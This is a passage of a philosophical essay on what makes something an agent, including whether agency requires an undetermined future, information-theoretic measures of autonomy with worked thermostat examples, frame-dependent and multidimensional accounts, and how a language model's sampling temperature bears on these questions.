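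No experiment of this kind can test the third premise, which concerns what makes a goal a system's own. The best way to assess it is to compare duplicates. Suppose engineers assemble an exact copy of an ordinary bacterium, molecule by molecule, to clean up oil spills, which the original also happens to do. The two cells eat the same things, repair the same damage and die in the same conditions. Someone who says that only the original is an agent must name something that its agency explains and that the copy lacks. This cannot be anything the cells do, because they behave identically.

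The difference between the two cells could be in their history, which explains why each exists and may determine who is to blame if the second one causes harm. Some useful words depend on history alone. A banknote can be a forgery even if it matches a real one perfectly. If someone wants "agent" to depend on history in the same way, no fact about the two cells will prove them wrong, and their disagreement with a person who calls both cells agents is only about the word.

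The disagreement about existing machines is about more than the meaning of "agent". A Go program and a bacterium differ in much more than their origins, because only the bacterium has anything to gain or lose.

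## Whether an agent must be undetermined

Some people deny that a thermostat is an agent because it cannot act differently from how it does. Its contacts have to close once the room is cold enough. A hare running from a fox seems different, because it darts left but could have darted right.

Someone who reasons this way about the thermostat and the hare may still call a chess program an agent because it is trying to win, even if it always plays the same move in the same position. But if a fixed response disqualifies the thermostat, it also disqualifies the program. If pursuing a goal is enough to make the program an agent, it should be enough for the thermostat, whose switching tends to bring the room to 20 degrees. A person who gives all three verdicts for these reasons has changed the definition of an agent between cases.

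Despite this objection, the verdicts may still be right, because the thermostat and the program may differ in some other way that matters, such as the variety of means by which each can reach its goal. But anyone who excludes the thermostat because its inputs fix its output must exclude the program for the same reason. It is also unclear what the hare has that both machines lack, because "it could have done otherwise" has several meanings.

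### Four ways to be determined

People who call a system "determined" may mean any of these:

- The laws of nature and the complete present state of the world allow only one future.
- The system has a fixed response, which means that it always answers the same input in the same way.
- An observer can predict what the system will do.
- The system has only one option, given the terms in which we describe it.

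A system governed by deterministic laws can still respond differently to the same input. Because of its magnet, an ordinary thermostat can be either on or off at 20 degrees, depending on earlier temperatures. A chess program that looks only at the board always plays the same move in a given position. So if a fixed response disqualifies a system from agency, the chess program is a worse candidate than the thermostat. The thermostat's response becomes fixed if we count past temperatures as part of its input, but a hare's might too if we counted everything that had ever happened to it.

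Predictability depends on who is predicting. A weak player cannot foresee a strong program's moves, but anyone with a copy of the program can find them by running it. Many programs use a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The sequence is unpredictable only to people who don't know the seed. Conversely, chance events can be predictable in large numbers. On the usual interpretation of quantum theory, nothing fixes when a particular radium atom will decay, yet we know almost exactly how much of a gram of radium will be left in a year.

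Finally, the number of options an agent has depends on how we describe it. The rules of chess allow about thirty moves in a typical position, so we can correctly say that a chess program has about thirty options, even though its code will select one of them. If we describe the program by its code and the contents of its memory, only that one move is possible.

### The case for an open future

Helen Steward defends the requirement of an open future in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). Philosophers usually ask whether determinism is compatible with free will. Steward argues that it is incompatible with agency of any kind. As Clarke explains in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, she means to include dancing, absent-mindedly scratching one's head, and the activities of cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms. Her argument is:

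1. If determinism is true, the future is not open.
2. If some animals move themselves, the future is open.
3. Some animals do move themselves.
4. Therefore, determinism is false.

The second premise depends on Steward's account of action. She thinks that to act is to settle something that nothing had settled before, such as whether and when one's leg will move. Philosophy Now reports her example of *Portia*, a jumping spider with a devious way of hunting. She holds that the simplest explanation of the hunt is that the future was open until the spider settled it. In a deterministic world, the laws and the state of the world a million years ago would already have settled which way the spider would go.

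The argument that an agent must be undetermined is powerful because it starts from the difference between acting and merely having things happen inside oneself. Biehl (2018) describes the same tension in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. If the laws of physics determine everything that happens, no agent seems to have made any of it happen. He adds that we still need to explain why regions of space that contain humans are usually far more dangerous than regions that don't, although the same laws hold in both.

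Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, notes that Steward regards agency as incompatible with a standard version of indeterminism as well as with determinism. If random events in a spider's nerves settled which way it went, the spider itself would not have settled it. Steward therefore requires that the whole animal settle what it does. This requirement separates spiders from thermostats, because physical laws that leave the future open would also leave it open for the atoms in a thermostat's metal strip.

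Beebee thinks that Steward needs a stronger case for the incompatibility. One difficulty is that the second and third premises seem to need different senses of "move themselves". We can see the difference between a spider that moves itself and one that a boy moves with strings, but we cannot see whether the first spider had two possible futures. If moving oneself means only what we can observe, the third premise is obvious, but the second needs further argument. The second is secure if moving oneself means settling what nothing earlier had settled, but then watching spiders gives us no reason to believe the third.

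Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter try to avoid this difficulty by arguing from physics that the future is open. In *Free Agents* (2023), Mitchell holds that indeterminacy among particles leaves some outcomes open, and that the organisation of the whole organism can then determine what happens. In his thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), which Mitchell supervised, Potter argues that modern physics does not support the idea that past conditions fix our choices. He then develops a model of deliberation in which more than one action is physically possible and the agent has enough control to choose between them. He concludes that such choices are neither predetermined nor matters of luck.

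*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a reply to Potter and Mitchell, objects that an agent can control a choice only by determining it. Suppose we could replay the hare's escape a hundred times from exactly the same conditions, and it went left seventy times and right thirty times. Nothing about the hare would explain why it went left in one replay and right in another, because it was the same at the start of each. Potter and Mitchell can rightly answer that the hare controls something more important, namely that it runs for cover and not toward the fox, but this would be just as true if it went left all hundred times. Indeterminism therefore doesn't seem to give the hare any more control, though it may free the hare from its past.

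### Determined but in control

Compatibilists think that agents could exist in a deterministic world. One of them, Dennett, argues that people confuse being determined with being controlled. The dice thrower in Babcock and McShea's example determines how the dice land but doesn't control it. If someone could make the dice land as they wished, they would be the agent of the result, even if their decision to throw a six had deterministic causes.

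In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett argues that the past does not control us, even if it determines what we do. A controller needs feedback from the thing it controls in order to correct it, and the past gets no feedback from us.

This reply needs a stronger notion of control than Babcock and McShea's, which requires only that changes in one thing reliably show up in another. By that standard, the weather controls a thermostat, and the remote past might control everyone in a deterministic world. On Dennett's stronger notion, a controller can bring something into a chosen state and correct it when it strays. The weather doesn't control the thermostat in this sense, but the thermostat controls the room, at least if a state set by a lever counts as "chosen". This kind of control therefore explains how a deterministic hare could be an agent, but gives no reason to exclude the thermostat.

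### Options at the agent's level

Other compatibilists hold that an agent could have done otherwise even if physics is deterministic. The philosopher Christian List argues for this in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2014). Suppose that a hare is tired, has seen the fox and has cover on both sides. Countless arrangements of the particles in its body fit this description. Under deterministic laws, some of these arrangements might lead to a dash to the left and the others to a dash to the right. The hare's psychological state would then have two possible futures, even though each arrangement has only one. List thinks that claims about what an agent can do belong at the psychological level, where both futures are possible.

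A roulette ball also has many possible futures if we describe it only as spinning round the wheel. List can answer that possible futures count as options only if the best explanation of the system treats it as choosing between them, and that nobody needs to explain a roulette ball that way. This is a good answer, but it means that we must decide that something is an agent before we can say that it has options. His account can let the hare count as an agent even if determinism is true, but it can't serve as a separate test that the hare passes and the thermostat fails.

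Christopher Taylor and Dennett apply a related idea to chess programs in *Who's Afraid of Determinism?* (2002). They imagine two programs that play a long series of games on a deterministic computer, with a pseudo-random number generator to vary their play. One program loses a game in which it did not castle, and someone asks whether it could have. If we restore the computer to exactly the same state, the program will make the same move again. But a programmer who asks this question wants to know what the program would do in slightly different conditions, such as if the generator had produced another number. In this sense, the program could have castled if it came close to doing so, but not if it had no instructions for castling.

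The thermostat also passes this test, since it would have switched on if the room had been half a degree colder. If "could have done otherwise" means this in every case, it is true of the thermostat, the hare and the chess program, so it can't justify excluding only the thermostat.

### A measure of autonomy

A system whose surroundings dictate everything it does still differs from one that contributes something itself. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, propose measuring this difference in bits, the units of uncertainty in information theory. Before a fair coin lands, we have one bit of uncertainty about the result, and once we know the result we have none.

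Suppose that an observer tries to predict a system's next state. The autonomy of the system is

A = H(next state | environment) − H(next state | environment, present state)

where H stands for the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows whatever is to the right of the bar. The first term is high if the environment does not dictate what happens next. The second term is low if the system's own present state, together with the environment, does settle it. A system needs both to get a high score.

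The formula works best for systems that cannot affect their environment, so this example uses three switches in a laboratory with no heater connected. Every minute a technician makes the air cold, mild or warm, with equal probability and independently of earlier minutes. The first switch is a memoryless thermostat, which is on when the air is cold and off otherwise. The second ignores the air and flips a fair coin every minute. The third is an ordinary thermostat with an on-off band, which turns on in cold air, turns off in warm air and stays as it was in mild air.

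An observer who knows the present temperature can predict the memoryless thermostat perfectly, so both terms are zero, and so is its autonomy. For the coin-flipping switch, both terms are one bit, because knowing its present position doesn't help to predict the next flip. Its autonomy is therefore 1 − 1 = 0.

The thermostat with a band is predictable in cold or warm air. In mild air, which occurs a third of the time, it is equally likely to be on or off, so the observer has one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is ⅓ × 1 = 0.33 bits. Learning the switch's position reduces this to zero, so the thermostat's autonomy is 0.33 − 0 = 0.33 bits.

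If the observer also knows earlier temperatures, the switch's position is uncertain only when the air was mild at every recorded time, because any cold or warm minute reveals where the switch was. The thermostat's autonomy is ⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 0.11 bits with two recorded temperatures and 0.04 bits with three. Its autonomy approaches zero as the record gets longer.

The table adds two switches that don't respond to the air. One changes position every minute, starting from a position the observer doesn't know. The other does the same but fails to change one time in ten.

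| Switch | Uncertainty given the present temperature | Uncertainty given its position too | Autonomy | Autonomy given the whole history of temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless thermostat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipping switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermostat with an on-off band | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Alternating switch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating switch that sometimes fails | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

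A deterministic device scores highest, and adding chance to it nearly halves its score. The coin-flipping switch, whose future is completely undetermined, scores no higher than the memoryless thermostat. So the formula doesn't measure freedom from determinism. The two thermostats differ in memory, which Bertschinger (2009) notes is closely related to autonomy. The score doesn't measure agency either, because an alternating switch pursues no goal.

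The last column raises the question of whether stored information belongs to the system that stores it. The thermostat's score disappears because everything its switch stores came from the air. But a hare also learned from its surroundings where the gaps in the hedge are, and it would be strange to say that this knowledge makes it less of an agent. Comparing against the present temperature therefore seems fairer, although a small magnet then gives a thermostat some autonomy. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) extends the measure to longer histories. It also shows that widening a system's boundary never lowers its autonomy, so the score depends partly on what we count as the system.

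Biehl's definition of action corresponds to the first term of the formula. A system acts at a given moment if, in another possible history, its environment is the same at that moment but its next state is different. Under this definition, the thermostat with a band acts only in mild air, and the coin-flipping switch acts all the time. Biehl recognises that the definition does not ensure that the system determines its own next state, and he leaves that to a separate account of what makes something a single entity.

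A thermostat that controls a heater is a harder case, because the thermostat and the room affect each other. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment and measuring how well the system's present state predicts its next state. But a memoryless thermostat in a slow-warming room will stay on for many minutes, so its present state predicts its next state well even though the room stores the information. Bertschinger and colleagues offer a causal version of the measure for cases where we know how system and environment interact.

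Even this doesn't help if the system and its environment determine the next state only in combination. Take a bedside lamp with a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. If someone is as likely to press the button as not, knowing only whether they pressed it gives us no information about whether the lamp will be on, and neither does knowing only whether it was on before. Together, the two facts determine whether it will be on. By the formula above, the lamp has one bit of autonomy. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, suggest counting only information that the system's state provides by itself and the environment does not, which would give the lamp zero. They leave open whether this is the better measure.

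Ingel and colleagues also applied the formula to a program that was learning to copy a repeating sequence. They often hid the current item, so the program had to rely on memory. Its autonomy rose through most of the training and fell slightly near the end, when its behaviour was close to optimal. They stopped the learning for each measurement, so they were measuring frozen policies.

No measure of autonomy is generally accepted. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compares several on simple artificial agents evolved to navigate. Some depend only on the task and the agent's visible behaviour, while others also depend on its internal workings.

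### What variable behaviour shows

Biologists have found a good deal of behaviour that varies while the surroundings stay the same. In a study published in 2007, Alexander Maye, Björn Brembs and two colleagues fixed individual fruit flies to an instrument that recorded their attempts to turn. In one condition, a plain white screen surrounded the fly. The flies kept trying to turn left and right with nothing to turn toward. The timing of these attempts pointed to an unstable process in the fly's brain. Simple random noise would have made a turn equally likely at every moment, but the timing had a more complex structure.

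This is good evidence that a fly is not a device with a fixed response to its present surroundings, and it also counts against the idea that a fly is such a device with some noise added. But it does not show that the laws governing the fly leave its future open, because unstable processes can be deterministic. For example, a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, follows deterministic laws but swings irregularly. Nobody can predict its motion for long, because a tiny difference at the start soon becomes a large one.

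The evidence from bacteria has the same limits. In 1976 John Spudich and Daniel Koshland reported that genetically identical cells of *Salmonella*, grown in the same conditions, took different lengths of time to return to normal tumbling after a stimulus. These differences persisted, so at least part of the variation came from lasting differences inside the cells rather than from new random events at each response. In 2004 Ekaterina Korobkova, Philippe Cluzel and colleagues found that the behaviour of single *E. coli* cells' motors drifted over periods of up to several minutes, even in unchanging surroundings. They attributed the drift to fluctuations in the cell's signalling network, and found that it depended on the amount of one of the enzymes that modify the cell's receptors.

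To show that an organism could have done otherwise, in the sense that matters to Steward, we would have to put it into exactly the same state twice and see whether it acted differently. Nobody can do this with a fly or even a bacterium. It is much easier with software, so the systems whose determinism we can check are mostly the ones whose agency people doubt.

Unpredictable behaviour can be useful to an organism whether or not it involves real chance. A hare escapes if the fox can't tell which way it will turn. The turn could result from a random event among the hare's molecules or from a deterministic process too complicated for the fox to follow. Natural selection would favour both kinds of hare equally, so the usefulness of unpredictable behaviour is no evidence that the future is undetermined.

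### A setting for randomness

We can vary the randomness of a language model's output while leaving nearly everything else unchanged. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. At lower temperatures it picks the most likely piece more often, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely pieces more often.

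Suppose that a model with tools is looking for a fault in a program. It gives a probability of 0.8 to searching the web next and 0.2 to opening a file. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Temperature | Search the web | Open the file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always pick the likeliest) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
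| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

At a temperature of 0, the system is deterministic, apart from small variations in the hardware's arithmetic. At a temperature of 1, its route may vary between attempts. In both cases it has the same task and tools, uses the results of its commands in the same way, and may find the fault. If it is an agent at one setting, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be one at the other.

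Even at a temperature of 1, a language model's software normally uses a pseudo-random number generator, so the same seed and inputs produce the same text. An engineer could replace the generator with a device that counts radioactive decays. The system's future would then be physically open, but its users would notice no change. If agency required only an open future, the engineer would have turned a non-agent into an agent by changing the source of its random numbers.

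Steward, Potter and Mitchell do not have to accept that conclusion, because they require the agent itself to settle or control what happens, and a counter of radioactive decays gives a language model no control. But then control distinguishes agents from other systems with open futures, and the example gives no reason to think that openness adds anything to control.

Randomness does matter when there is too much of it. At a very high sampling temperature, a language model produces nonsense and can't pursue any task. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* accepts agents that choose deterministically and agents that sometimes choose at random in proportion to how good each action seems. It requires only that their modelling and choosing not be entirely random, since behaviour with no structure cannot serve a goal. This restriction seems right, and it depends on whether behaviour can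 be useful rather than on whether it is determined.

### Which definitions change between cases

Most of the main definitions of agency don't mention determinism, so the objection doesn't refute them. The table applies each criterion separately to an ordinary thermostat, a hare and a deterministic chess program that learned by playing but no longer learns.

| An agent is a system that ... | Thermostat | Hare | Chess program |
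|---|---|---|---|
| uses feedback to pursue a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, during a game |
| goals explain better than a mechanical rule does | Close call | Yes | Yes |
| would change its policy if its actions had different effects | No | Yes | No |
| maintains itself | No | Yes | No |
| has learned to act on what its internal states indicate | No | Yes | Yes |
| settles what nothing earlier had settled | No | Yes, if the future is open | No |
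| can respond differently to the same present input | Yes, within its band | Yes | No |

A definition can consistently exclude the thermostat but include the hare and the chess program by requiring that an agent learn, and perhaps by requiring that its behavior be better explained with goals than without them. Neither requirement implies that an agent must be undetermined. In the maze experiments of *Agents and Devices*, a triangle that moved at random was probably not an agent, although its moves were the hardest to predict. Steward's definition is also consistent, but it excludes the chess program and makes the hare's agency depend on whether physics leaves its actions undetermined.

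The definition in the original objection is the one that changes between cases. It uses the last row of the table for the thermostat and the hare, but the first row for the chess program. Even so, the thermostat passes in the last row because of its magnet, which is not the intended verdict.

Other accounts can seem to require that agents be undetermined if they explain their verdicts loosely. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) deny that a thermostat is an agent because it "merely reacts" and cannot evaluate alternatives or act on them. Taken alone, this sounds as if an agent must have open options, but their formal requirement concerns memory and rules. They sort systems into those without memory, those with memory but fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity,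 and only systems of the last kind can be agents. A deterministic learning program can meet this requirement, while a random number generator with fixed rules cannot.

Kagan and colleagues are less consistent about where thermostats belong. They put classical on-off thermostats in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the middle one. They also say that one can work out a lowest-class system's input from its output, apart from noise. But if a heater is on, we can infer only that the room is cold, not how cold it is, so even a memoryless thermostat seems to fail this condition. This inconsistency does not affect their verdict on agency, because both classes fall short of the requirement.

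Potter and Mitchell claim that organisms are not "mere stimulus-response machines", but the phrase has two possible meanings, and the verdict could depend on which one is used. If a stimulus-response machine is one whose present input fixes its output, an ordinary thermostat isn't one, because its magnet makes its output depend on its previous state too. If it is any machine whose input and internal state together fix its output, the thermostat is one, but so is every organism in a deterministic world. To be consistent, Potter and Mitchell would have to apply the same meaning to both thermostats and organisms.

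## Whether there is a single fact about what is an agent

Even if we settle on one meaning of "agent", we still have to decide other things before we can say whether a thermostat is one, such as whether the heater is part of the thermostat and what its goal is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, argues that these decisions are arbitrary. If so, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on a set of choices, which the paper calls a reference frame.

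### Four choices

The paper keeps two of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, having a boundary and being the source of one's actions, and splits the third, normativity, into having a goal and adapting to pursue it. It argues that we can't apply any of these four conditions without first making a choice.

Its example for boundaries comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, we could draw a program's boundary around a whole neural network and its random number generator, or around just the network's last few layers. Even which policy is best can depend on where we draw the boundary.

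A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not. For harder cases, the paper relies on *Discovering Agents*, whose procedure may find an agent or none, depending on the choice of variables.

The paper's main example for goals is a broken thermostat that gives the command "20 degrees" whatever happens in the room. We can still say its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees. We can even say that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

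This problem has a more general version in reinforcement learning, where researchers describe a goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. A system pursues the goal perfectly if no other policy would earn a higher total. If the reward is always zero, every policy earns a total of zero, so the working thermostat, the broken one and the rock all pursue this goal perfectly, whatever they do. Anyone who infers goals from behaviour therefore needs a further principle to exclude such empty goals. Preferring simple goals wouldn't be enough, since this goal seems about as simple as a goal can be.

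The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and he thought the important question was what it adapts to.

The table applies all four choices to an ordinary thermostat.

| Condition | A choice on which the thermostat passes | A choice on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The strip, contacts and heater form one system | They are only parts of a larger system, the house |
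| Source of action | We record the temperature, the contacts and the heater, and the contacts start the heater | We also record the user, who starts the heater by moving the lever |
| Goal | Any state that it restores after a disturbance counts | Only a state that matters to the system itself counts |
| Adaptation | Any change in its output counts | Only a change in its switching rule counts |

Abel and his co-authors describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not define a frame mathematically or prove their claim formally. A proof would have to do more than show that each condition for agency depends on the frame. If a system met one condition only in frames where it failed another, it would not be an agent in any frame, even though both conditions depended on the frame.

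### Does having to choose make the choice arbitrary?

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. We have to choose a frame to state the passenger's speed, but the frame then determines the answer. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may both be right, and may stop disagreeing once each says what they are counting as its boundary and its goal.

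The comparison with velocity is imperfect in two ways. First, anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one answer into the other by adding or subtracting 100, but nobody has found a rule for converting verdicts about agency between frames. Second, all steadily moving frames are equally good in mechanics, but frames for agency clearly are not. For example, we could draw a boundary around the thermostat's lever and a chair across the room, but asking what this "system" wants would not help us predict anything.

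*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which is how Dennett justifies the intentional stance. The paper leaves open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but if any is, the choice is not arbitrary. Such a principle may not always select a single frame. It probably doesn't for the thermostat, because describing it as an agent works about as well as describing it as a device. But a hare plausibly counts as an agent in every frame that helps us predict what it will do, and a rock in none. The paper allows for such cases, since it claims that verdicts vary for "many" or "nearly all" systems, not for every system.

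### What an observer cannot choose

A theorem about control systems helps separate what is up to the observer from what isn't. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, let an observer choose a "good set", the combined states of a system and its surroundings that count as success. For a thermostat, these might be all states where the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the system and its surroundings never leave once in it.

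Suppose that a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If we start at 20 degrees with the heater on, the states follow one another like this:

20 (on) → 21 (off) → 20 (off) → 19 (on) → 20 (on)

The cycle repeats forever and stays between 19 and 25 degrees, so the thermostat is a good regulator for that range. If the observer chooses 22 to 25 degrees instead, it isn't a good regulator, because the room will eventually cool to 21 whatever its starting temperature. If the contacts stick and the heater never turns off, the room gets hotter than 25 degrees, so the thermostat fails for the original range too. The observer chooses the range but doesn't decide whether the thermostat keeps the room within it.

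An observer can still make the stuck thermostat pass by choosing "the heater is on" as the good set. If the good set contains every possible state, any system passes, much as it does with a reward of zero. So the observer needs a reason to prefer some good sets to others. Virgo and colleagues think this reason comes from outside the system's dynamics, for example from a designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about how an organism evolved.

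They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them in response to what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones. But the paper says the interpretation "is not arbitrary", because the patterns that make it possible are real.

As they point out, their definition treats the system and its surroundings alike, apart from a detail of timing. The thermostat and the room keep each other in the cycle, and nothing in the definition makes the thermostat the agent instead of the room. They rely on the observer's stance to make that distinction.

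### Who draws the observer's boundary?

Barandiaran and colleagues think observers cannot have such a basic role. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Something must therefore be an individual without anyone marking it off.

They believe living things are individuals of this kind and robots are not. In their view, people treat a robot as one thing because its parts hold together and it does something its designer or an observer finds useful. Gravity likewise holds a planetary system together, but astronomers decide partly by convention what belongs to it.

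The regress argument works against the view that observers bring agents into existence, but frame-dependence does not require that view. A person who measures a train's speed is also moving, yet nobody has to measure that person's speed first. Similarly, a hare can be a distinct animal before anyone studies it, even if biologists can reasonably draw its boundary with or without its gut bacteria. Even if the regress shows that something must mark itself off, it doesn't show that every agent must. For example, an engineer could mark herself off, and a robot could be an agent within a boundary that she drew.

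Barandiaran and his co-authors belong to the "enactive" tradition, which explains minds by what living bodies do. Some who write in its terms want to keep the observer in the account of agency. *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy* (Cummins, 2014) holds that the concept of agency is closely tied to who is observing and how they frame what they see. Cummins thinks enactive writers probably know this but risk serious misunderstanding if they don't say it.

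Horibe and Suzuki try to separate a system's own organisation from an observer's interpretation by looking at "internal coarse-graining", in which the system itself ignores some differences and responds to others. For example, *E. coli* responds to the concentration of sugar around it and ignores where each molecule is, so concentration is a natural variable for describing the cell. This is a good way to limit the choice of variables, but it doesn't by itself distinguish the cell from the thermostat, because the thermostat's strip responds to temperature and ignores the motion of each molecule of air.

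### Real agents and useful fictions

Biologists can describe organisms as agents without claiming that they are. In Quanta Magazine, Okasha insists that saying organisms are agents is different from saying they behave as if they were. A review of his 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the second idea with a cactus, whose spines evolved as protection against plant-eating animals. A biologist can treat the cactus as an agent that uses spines as a strategy for its goal of surviving. This is a fiction, since a cactus doesn't reason about how to protect itself, but it directs the biologist's attention to what the spines are for.

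The fiction that a cactus is an agent is useful because natural selection favoured cacti that were good at surviving. It would not help us understand a plant that formed by chance yesterday, even though that plant might behave just like any other. It also works well for spines, which a cactus grows but doesn't obviously use to *do* anything. So its usefulness is not good evidence that a cactus is literally an agent.

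Biologists have wanted more than a heuristic. According to Okasha's paper *Goal attributions in biology*, they adopted the word "teleonomy", which dates from 1958, for a kind of goal-directedness that was meant to be objective and scientifically important. They wanted to distinguish it from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan. Someone who uses agency only as a heuristic gives up the aim of objectivity. They can consistently treat a thermostat as an agent when looking for a fault in the heating and as a mechanism when designing a better bimetallic strip, but they cannot say whether the thermostat acts.

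### A loose cluster

Another possibility is that "agent" has no definition because it refers to a loose cluster of traits. Learning, planning, pursuing goals and maintaining oneself tend to occur together in animals, so the word applies clearly to them. On this view, a system with enough of these traits is an agent, and no particular trait is required.

A forum post called *We are confused about agency* compares agency with life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and face the same physical limits, but they work through many different mechanisms. The author thinks the same is true of agents and sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited resources, which include all real agents. Readers objected that someone could have said much the same about biology before Darwin, or about space and time before Einstein. The objection is fair because a subject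 can look like a loose cluster until someone finds what unifies it.

The cluster view also makes it easy to be inconsistent. A chess program plans and a bacterium maintains itself, but neither does both. Anyone who says only one of them has enough traits to be an agent must explain how much each trait counts and use the same weights for every other system.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* avoids this by denying that there is a single correct notion of agency. It accepts that different fields may need different notions, and for its own purposes chooses the kind of agency that people show when they deliberate. Each notion can then have a precise definition. The drawback is that a biologist who calls a bacterium an agent and a philosopher who denies it may not be disagreeing about anything, so the question "is it an agent?" is incomplete unless it specifies which notion is meant.

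Kagan and colleagues also decline to endorse one definition. They present changeable rules as a necessary condition for agency on a range of plausible definitions, so the condition can be used only to rule things out as agents.

### Profiles instead of verdicts

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) recommends thinking of agency as having several dimensions, each more or less developed, instead of looking for a canonical definition. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five:

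- **Goal-directedness:** the system seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and keeps to them when something disturbs it.
- **Autonomy:** it functions without anyone prompting it and, at higher levels, relies on what it has learned.
- **Efficacy:** it affects the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, using what it has learned about which steps lead to which results.
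- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons, which Dung suggests may require the ability to reflect on them.

A system's profile is its position on all five dimensions. Dung's definitions suggest roughly the following profiles for a thermostat, a bacterium, a hare, and a chess program that learned by playing and searches many moves ahead.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
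|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal, if any | Minimal | High, in one room | None | None |
| *E. coli* | Minimal | Minimal | High, on a small scale | None | None |
| Hare | At least minimal | High | High | Some | Doubtful |
| Chess program | High | Some | Low | High | Doubtful |

Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, a hare has more agency than a thermostat. But the rule can't rank a thermostat against a chess program, because the thermostat heats a real room without planning, while the program plans well but only moves pieces on a virtual board. Even the hare and the program can't be ranked if the program plans further ahead than the hare.

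A profile therefore applies to every system in the same way, but it doesn't determine which systems are agents. Dung adds the rule that a system is not an agent if it falls below the minimum on every dimension. Since Dung thinks the other four dimensions presuppose some goal-directedness, the verdict depends on goal-directedness alone. A table fails because it does nothing, and a pocket calculator fails because it doesn't continually seek or maintain any state. The thermostat probably passes, since it restores the temperature after a disturbance, though one could object that it does so in too few kinds of situation. Anyone who wants a yes or no from a profile has to set a minimum, and people can disagree about the minimum just as they disagreed about the definition.

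Accounts that divide agency into dimensions can also disagree about what the dimensions are. Dung wants an account that could apply to systems of any origin and material, so that it can describe differences among artificial systems. Dung's five dimensions don't include self-maintenance, so a bacterium's continual rebuilding of itself doesn't count towards its agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness as four separate conditions in organisms, whereas Dung treats the first two as dimensions of agency. *Agency from a causal perspective* proposes eight dimensions, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use four, according to The Living Library's summary of their work.

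### Amounts and kinds

Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), also avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics they associate with "increasing agency" in algorithms, such as long-term planning and the ability to reach a goal without being told how. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, call the idea of increasing agency nonsensical. They describe such talk as "commensuration", which means turning differences of kind into differences of amount.

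Any single score for agency depends on how its dimensions are weighted. Suppose we give the thermostat 3 points for efficacy and none for planning, and the chess program 1 for efficacy and 3 for planning. The program wins by 4 points to 3, but if efficacy counts double, the thermostat wins by 6 to 5. Nothing about either machine determines which weights to use. Dung avoids this problem by keeping the dimensions separate, but it can also arise within a single dimension. Dung's autonomy covers both starting without a prompt and learning. A bacterium does the first without learning much, while a program may learn a great deal but do nothing until someone starts it.

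Timaite and Castelle go further and argue that agency is something people attribute to one another (and sometimes to machines) in particular social situations, rather than a property of individuals. They connect it with who is held accountable for what happens. Part of their evidence comes from languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can mark "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" differently from "the boy" in "the boy fell". These markings give researchers clues about whom speakers treat as an agent. Timaite and Castelle also warn that calling AI models agents may help companies avoid blame for what the models do.

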